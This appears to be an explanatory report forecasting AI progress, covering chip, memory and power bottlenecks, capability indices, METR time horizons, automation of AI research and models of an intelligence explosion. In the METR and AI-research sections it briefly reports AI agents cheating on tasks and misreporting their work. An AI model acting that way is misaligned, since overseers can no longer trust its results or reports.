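Making an AI chip takes several kinds of factory, and better designs don't add any of them. One kind uses lithography machines to print the processor. Another makes high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Advanced packaging then joins the two. If any of these is in short supply, expanding the others doesn't produce more finished AI chips. Jalapeño needs the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, probably from Samsung, and a packaging process that Nvidia's latest chips also use.

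By May 2026, memory was in short supply. Software can relieve such a shortage faster than construction can. For example, VerTQ uses an algorithm from Google that compresses the data a language model stores about the text it is working on to less than a quarter of its original size. But this kind of compression frees up memory only once, and lasting growth still requires more factories.

The chip production loop would run fast if AI and robots did most of the work of building and supplying chip factories. Robots are still far from that. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models can give robot arms and drones high-level instructions.

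Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks control is what robots are missing, and that better AI will provide it. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines. An AI that could do every remote job would have to master mechanical engineering and animation, and Binder argues the same skills would let it operate a robot. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

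To estimate how fast an economy of such robots could grow, Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today there is little point in doubling the number of factories, because nobody would be available to staff the new ones. If factories could build robots to staff them, nearly all output could go into more machines. Binder calculates that physical output would then double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Doubling in a year would require each dollar's worth of machines and buildings to produce about 69 cents' worth of new ones annually, on top of replacing whatever wore out.

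That is the pace of an economy that has already automated production. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Investors competing for machinery and construction would push up their prices at first, so chip factories might cost more early in the boom.

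Others who expect rapid growth differ widely on the details. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year, much as American car factories switched to making planes in the Second World War. It also cites modelling by Epoch AI in which robots costing less than $10,000 raise economic growth to 30% a year. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years, less than half as fast as in Binder's automated economy.

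Most economists doubt that anything like this will happen, and financial markets don't seem to expect faster growth either. 80,000 Hours replies that most economic models treat AI as a tool for human workers and leave out the possibility that it replaces them. Binder considers the case where robots can't do one task in 20. People freed from the other 19 tasks could do that one, so production could still grow 20-fold before workers ran short.

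This argument is weaker for chips than for most goods. Much semiconductor know-how is unwritten, as Forethought noted, so a former car worker couldn't quickly take over a job at ASML. The American tables are also a limited guide to making the most advanced lithography machines, because the United States imports them, and an average over 402 industries can't show how fast robots could learn to build one.

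These forecasts also don't give a firm date. Binder says nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If it arrived in 2030, total production would still take several more years to double, and most chips in the early 2030s would come from factories that people built.

### Electricity

For some companies, power is already scarcer than chips. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has enough money and floor space but is limited by its data-centre power. That is why OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt.

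Connecting a data centre to the grid is often the slowest step. Delays at the utility regularly last longer than chip delivery or construction, which takes about two years. The utility may have to build power lines and install electrical transformers before the data centre can draw its full power.

Some operators therefore generate their own electricity. xAI relies heavily on on-site generation for its Colossus 2 data centre because the grid connection is far behind the rest of the project. On-site gas turbines let a company start sooner, but manufacturers have to build them, so if every operator chose this route, they would be waiting for turbines instead of grid connections.

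So far, AI's clearest contribution has been to help get more computing out of the same electricity. In OpenAI's tests on three models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, at peak output, as the Nvidia systems in the comparison. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño still did better, though OpenAI supplied the figures. For a company that can't get more power, a 1.5-fold gain is like having a data centre 50% larger without new power lines. Only part of the gain is due to AI, since people made most of the design decisions.

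The energy loop would run quickly only if AI and robots did most of the work of making and installing turbines, transformers and solar panels. Binder expects electricity generation to grow relatively slowly, because electricity is already a large part of the economy and needs a lot of capital to expand. In his model, generation doubles about four years after the arrival of AI that can do human work, and again two years later.

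If such AI arrived at the start of 2028 and investors responded at once, electricity generation would double by 2032 and quadruple by 2034. That would be too late to support the current growth in chip sales, which would push AI's electricity demand above today's average US generation by the end of 2030. A country that refused to burn more fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Binder estimates that, with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, the automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

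Some companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. This would help only with energy, because the chips would still come from the same factories on Earth. Rockets would also have to carry up the panels, chips and radiators for cooling. Orbital data centres matter more to estimates of how far AI could eventually grow than to forecasts for the next few years.

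### Local opposition

Residents can also stop a data centre that has chips, money and electricity. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly every vote, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

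The result of these votes was lopsided enough that a developer should expect to lose wherever opponents can force a vote. But the votes don't measure opinion across the whole country, because a measure reaches the ballot only where enough people already care about it. A count of measures also doesn't show how many gigawatts the industry lost.

Companies can build elsewhere, since 41 local measures leave most of the country open. Binder similarly argues that if one state bans robots, the factories will move to another. But moving a data centre project means searching for a site again, and the next one may have a worse grid connection. On-site gas turbines could also strengthen opposition, because they add to the local air pollution that residents already object to.

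More capable AI doesn't obviously shorten this delay. It could write planning applications faster or find sites that need less water, but a public hearing or an election would take as long as before. If people also lost their jobs to AI, they might become less willing to accept data centers nearby.

### How far each loop could go

These delays affect how fast the feedback loops run. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to answer a separate question, how much total growth is physically possible, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They call the paper a rough research note and ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

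| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 to match human learning, then 4 to 12 more | 9 to 17 (midpoint 13) |
| Chip technology, current approach | about 200 times as much computing per joule | about 2 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | from 10^13 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule | about 6.5, including the 2 above |
| Chip production, energy on Earth | 100 times the share of electricity × 3,000 times the energy | about 5 |
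| Chip production, solar power in space | a billion times more energy again | 9 more |

The first 5 orders of magnitude for software are the gap between the 10^29 FLOP assumed for training GPT-6 and the 10^24 FLOP of a human's lifetime of learning. The other 4 to 12 come from ways software might be more efficient than the brain. For instance, people spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution had to build brains within biological limits. Forethought later put the total at 12, which leaves 7 for this second part.

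The assumed starting point already looks too high. OpenAI used nearly 10^27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, about a hundredth of the assumed amount. If 10^27 FLOP is enough for AI that matches top human experts, the remaining room for software progress would shrink by two orders of magnitude, because AI would already be closer to the same final limit when it reached that level.

The chip technology figure has a firmer basis in Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, so the limit is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle allow more operations per joule than the limit.

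Energy sets the limit on chip production, so the same limit applies to the energy loop. Davidson and colleagues put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1% to 0.3% and thought it could rise to 10% to 30%. They also estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. AI's share has since risen to roughly 0.6% of average world electricity use, based on the 20 GW or so that AI chips and their data centres would have drawn at full load by January 2026. The share can therefore grow only about 17- to 50-fold, but combined with the 3,000-fold increase in energy, that still leaves room for about five orders of magnitude of growth.

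None of these limits is close enough to matter in the early 2030s. The work chips do per watt has been growing by about 28% a year, and at that rate a 200-fold improvement would take more than 20 years. If AI's energy use doubled every year, it would take about 18 years to grow 300,000-fold.

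## How fast are AI capabilities growing, and when will AI do most AI research?

Forecasters who know how many chips AI will have in 2031 still have to predict what AI will be able to do with them. Most tests can't track capabilities for long because the best models soon get nearly every question right. Two measures have stayed useful for longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a person.

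### One score from many tests

Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would favour whichever models happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI gets round this with item response theory, a method from education for comparing students who sat different exams. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set it out, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

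score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known results at once. Models rate highly if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

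On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model rated 160 on the index would be expected to score 50%, one rated 174 would score 80%, and one rated 188 would score 94%. Each 14-point step multiplies the odds of a right answer by about four, but the second step adds much less to the score than the first, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to a chart by the visualisation group Globaia. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the best score has risen about 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds that models without that training improve by only 6 points a year. Another five years at 14 points a year would add 70 points, more than the 52-point gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.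 It's hard to say what a model with that score could do, since today's benchmarks would probably be far too easy for it.

A single score also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167. By November, Epoch AI's newsletter listed Astra at 169 overall. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so old scores can move by a few points. Three points equals two or three months of progress at the current rate.

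High scores don't guarantee useful work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Progress also makes existing capabilities cheaper, though the rate depends a lot on the test and score chosen. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier estimates of price declines of 3-fold a year on one maths contest and 24-fold on another maths test, and a third estimate that ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

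If the cost of running a model of a given quality falls 10-fold a year, a lab could run 10 times as many AI workers of that quality each year on the same budget. But making a model cheaper doesn't help much with tasks it can't do at all.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's measure begins with people. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. AI agents then make six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. For each model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to the results:

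chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and s is how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/s). The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if s is 1, and about a tenth if s is 0.6. A model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week would then have an 80% horizon of between 4 and 10 hours.

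A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

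*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks and found that the doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days from 2023 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published as another update in November, used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

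The table extends these rates from a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. A month is 167 working hours and a year is 2,000.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | October 2027 | September 2029 |

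Even at the slowest rate, AI would be able to do year-long tasks before 2030, but the starting point is uncertain. METR warned that its earlier task set was unreliable above 16 hours. In that set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had cheated instead of doing the work.

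The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer, and they need no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It expects time horizons to differ by orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

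METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely reason for these poor results is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

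### What a compute slowdown would do

The trends above also ignore the possibility that compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out how much that would matter. They begin by assuming that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Researchers raise A by running experiments, which use their own compute, E:

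dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger λ means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, so each doubling of experimental compute eventually brings a little less than one doubling of algorithmic efficiency.

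If training and experimental compute grow together, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. From 2019 to 2025, compute and horizons both grew at steady exponential rates, which implies that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are logarithmic rates, so doubling each year is half the rate of quadrupling.)

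Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. With compute growing 4-fold a year, the horizon would double every 6.8 months, very close to the original trend. If companies stopped raising their spending, compute would grow only as fast as chips' performance per dollar, about 1.5-fold a year, and the horizon would take about 23 months to double. Over five years, the horizon would grow about 460-fold with the faster compute growth and about 6-fold with the slower.

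One forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes a constant growth rate after 2030. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033, rather than the 2029 expected without a slowdown. For 80% reliability on the same tasks, the delay is seven years. Week-long tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only two years, because AI makes most of the necessary progress before the slowdown begins.

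The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families allow a test of this idea because the models in each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude. Most of those horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. If the flattening is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

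AI seems to have already reached a time horizon of one work week, or 40 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there, it would have taken until around January 2028 to reach 40 hours, but GPT-6 Astra apparently reached it 13 months after GPT-5. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task set in between, though that change seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

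The model doesn't easily explain this speedup, because in it horizons can speed up this much only if compute does too. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4-fold a year, not much faster than before. New training methods probably account for some of the extra progress, and AI's own help with research may account for more. The model leaves out this help because it treats experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

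The faster trend also makes a slowdown in compute growth less important for the next few milestones. If AI can do month-long tasks in 2027, it will reach that point before compute growth slows. A slowdown would still matter a lot in the early 2030s. If the horizon's growth rate stayed proportional to compute's, flat spending would lengthen even today's doubling time of 131 days to about 15 months.

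### How much AI research does AI already do?

Kwa and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now about that long, and AI companies report a lot of automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects these reports. In the most striking one, Anthropic says the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

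A standard S-shaped curve through those two figures would reach 90% by January 2027. But the first quarter of the work is probably the easiest to hand over, and the rest may go much more slowly. The figures also depend on what Anthropic counts as high-level supervision. They don't show how much faster research has become, since AI could do a quarter of the work while people remain the bottleneck on the rest.

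OpenAI and Google have been vaguer. OpenAI reports that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google reports that almost all its coding, technical design and research ideation uses it to varying degrees. Those descriptions could fit a company where AI runs whole projects or one where people use it only as autocomplete. Chan and colleagues also report that models sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

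The amount of code is a poor measure of the amount of research. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and METR's Thomas Kwa has tried to work out what that implies for the speed of research, though others at METR disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise suggests that they are also writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as quick tests of unpromising ideas.

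Surveys of AI company staff don't settle the question. Anthropic had cited a survey of its employees in a risk report, but METR (2026) judged in May that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

METR later got much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the speedup.

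This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public part of the case relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. That version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

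In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought treats the assessment as a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

Anthropic said in June that Claude's judgement was far behind that of skilled people, but Chan and colleagues report that AI sometimes beats human experts at predicting which research ideas will work out and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system also came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

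AI may already be good at choosing the next experiment but still poor at choosing the project. Predicting whether an idea will work starts from an existing idea, and an experiment can settle the matter. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring. This difference could explain why models can do well at prediction even though METR found that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed.

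### When might AI take over the rest?

In 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026). OpenAI thus claimed to have met the first goal on time, though this was its own assessment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will be able to do AI research without any people.

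Chan and colleagues extend METR's recent trend and tentatively conclude that AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, got earlier dates by extrapolating Anthropic's internal automation data.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel revised that view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason. The researcher Ege Erdil remained more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month.

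| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research | mid-2027 |
| Todd | Research at Anthropic is close to fully automated | plausibly end of 2027 |
| OpenAI (a goal) | A true automated AI researcher exists | March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes research projects lasting months | mid-2028 |
| Clark | AI can do AI research without people | 60% by end of 2028 |
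| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |

The forecasts around 2028 are for different events. AI could complete most months-long projects and still need people to choose them, so Chan and colleagues could be right about mid-2028 even if the event Clark describes were still years away. Erdil's 2040 date is hard to compare with the others because "full automation" may mean automating all human work. That would also require robots and a willingness to use them, and AI could take over AI research long before then.

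The forecasts aren't independent either. Clark and Pachocki both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, and several dates depend on METR's trend or on Anthropic's internal data. Employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but their employers also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

AI will probably do most of the work in AI research before it can do all of it. At Anthropic, AI's share of the work could pass half during 2027 even if it grows far more slowly than it did between March and August 2026. Replacing the remaining people would take longer if they decide which projects are worth doing, because models have been weakest at that and automatic checking helps least with it. Patel's and Erdil's dates are far apart partly because nobody knows how long it will take to replace those people.

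## Can better software alone keep AI progress accelerating?

If AI could take over AI research tomorrow, progress would probably speed up at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, though it employs only thousands. It's much less clear whether progress would then keep getting faster without any new chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find. Most estimates suggest these two effects are close to balanced, and the data aren't good enough to show which is stronger.

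### When progress speeds up and when it fades

The usual test starts from a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of it for their time-horizon forecasts, with experimental compute as the only input. The more general form is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is again algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort of every kind, and δ is a constant. The two exponents represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

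λ depends on how much effort researchers duplicate by pursuing the same ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Dividing the equation by A shows the effect of β, which reflects ideas getting harder to find:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.5 and A has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement labs can make only once. Growth therefore fades if the number of human researchers stays fixed. Labs have avoided this so far by hiring more people and buying more compute.

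Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R equals K × A, where K is the compute they run on. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β. With K fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. Only twice as many are needed to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, the chips can run only 1.4 times as many, and progress slows.

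When growth is steady, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so researchers can estimate r from historical data without knowing λ or β separately.

But r alone doesn't determine how fast progress would accelerate. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, sets λ at 0.4 and β at 0.32, which makes r 1.25. With those values, if efficiency initially grew 3-fold a year, progress would take about ten years to become ten times as fast. By then software would have improved by 12.5 orders of magnitude, slightly more than Forethought's guess at how much it can improve in total. Chan and colleagues use values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 and get a tenfold speedup within about a year and a half. Results can differ this much because larger values of λ and β make progress accelerate sooner, even if their ratio is the same.

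### Estimates of r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared research effort with software improvements in five fields. The best data came from computer chess, where ratings of playing strength track progress, and gave an r of 0.83. Estimates for the other fields were mostly higher but much less certain. Even for chess, the researchers couldn't correct for the possibility that progress attracts research effort as well as resulting from it.

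Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used historical growth rates for several kinds of AI software to estimate that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for limited experimental compute. In another Forethought estimate, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r at 1.2. Their figure also includes gains in what AI can do, whereas the older estimates include only reductions in the compute needed to do the same thing. Davidson and colleagues estimated a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

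Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated an r of 1.89 for language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's research compute and staff, which had grown about 1.3 and 0.85 a year in logarithmic units. Weighting compute at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives growth in effort of 1.15 a year. Algorithmic efficiency had grown about 1.1 a year, and dividing that by the growth in effort gives an r of about 0.96.

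| Source | What it covers | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software, allowing for limited compute | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
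| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, including new capabilities | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, by papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, by OpenAI's inputs | 0.96 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI researchers | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The two language-model estimates from Ho and Whitfill differ by a factor of two because they measure effort differently. One counts language papers, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that transformers borrowed from computer vision. The other uses OpenAI's staff and chips, which leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. That research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise the estimate of r.

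Software progress is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Some earlier estimates also put λ above 1, which seems unrealistic because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. The range of estimates is therefore consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown.

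### More AI researchers or better ones

Jones's equation treats research effort as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

METR's tests suggest that there is a limit to how much progress adding more AI labour can produce. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1% speedup. The agents' results come from a single run in a test published in July 2026, and newer models may keep making progress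 for longer.

In Tadepalli's model, software progress can sustain acceleration only if it is fast enough at both cutting the cost of running AI researchers and increasing the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only the cost falls, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks, and if AI can do more tasks but costs the same to run, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more work.

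For cost, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading labs about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms, 0.92 to 0.86, gives an r of 1.07. For the share of tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and data on how long research tasks take people to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The resulting r is 3.45, well above 1, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

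Tadepalli then drew random values for all the uncertain inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more useful finding is that learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs together.

Tadepalli's calculation includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but not the compute needed for their experiments. Even an unlimited number of them might have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

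### Would experiments become the bottleneck?

The effect of fixed experimental compute depends on how easily research labour can replace it. Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but never fully makes up for missing compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, only the remaining third grows with AI labour, so the test becomes r/3 > 1. Their estimate of r is 1.89, which gives 0.63, well below the threshold.

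Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for fixed compute, and the ordinary test of r > 1 applies. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

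Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first estimated

ln(research compute per worker) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

This gave σ = 2.58, so labour seemed to replace compute easily. They then measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, dividing it by the compute used to train the lab's leading models. This lowered σ to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

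The same history can give opposite answers. Suppose the price of compute falls 10-fold while leading models come to need 100 times as much of it. An experiment the size of a leading model then costs 10 times as much. If a lab now spends a larger share of its budget on compute, it could be replacing workers with cheaper compute, or it could be paying for more expensive experiments that its workers can't do without.

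The data can't show which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs they were studying, never changed. The first result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

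Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which is another argument against the bottleneck. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow together, so r > 1 is again enough for acceleration. But this advantage disappears if experiments have to use models nearly as capable as the leading one, because better algorithms make the leading model more capable too. The lab can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

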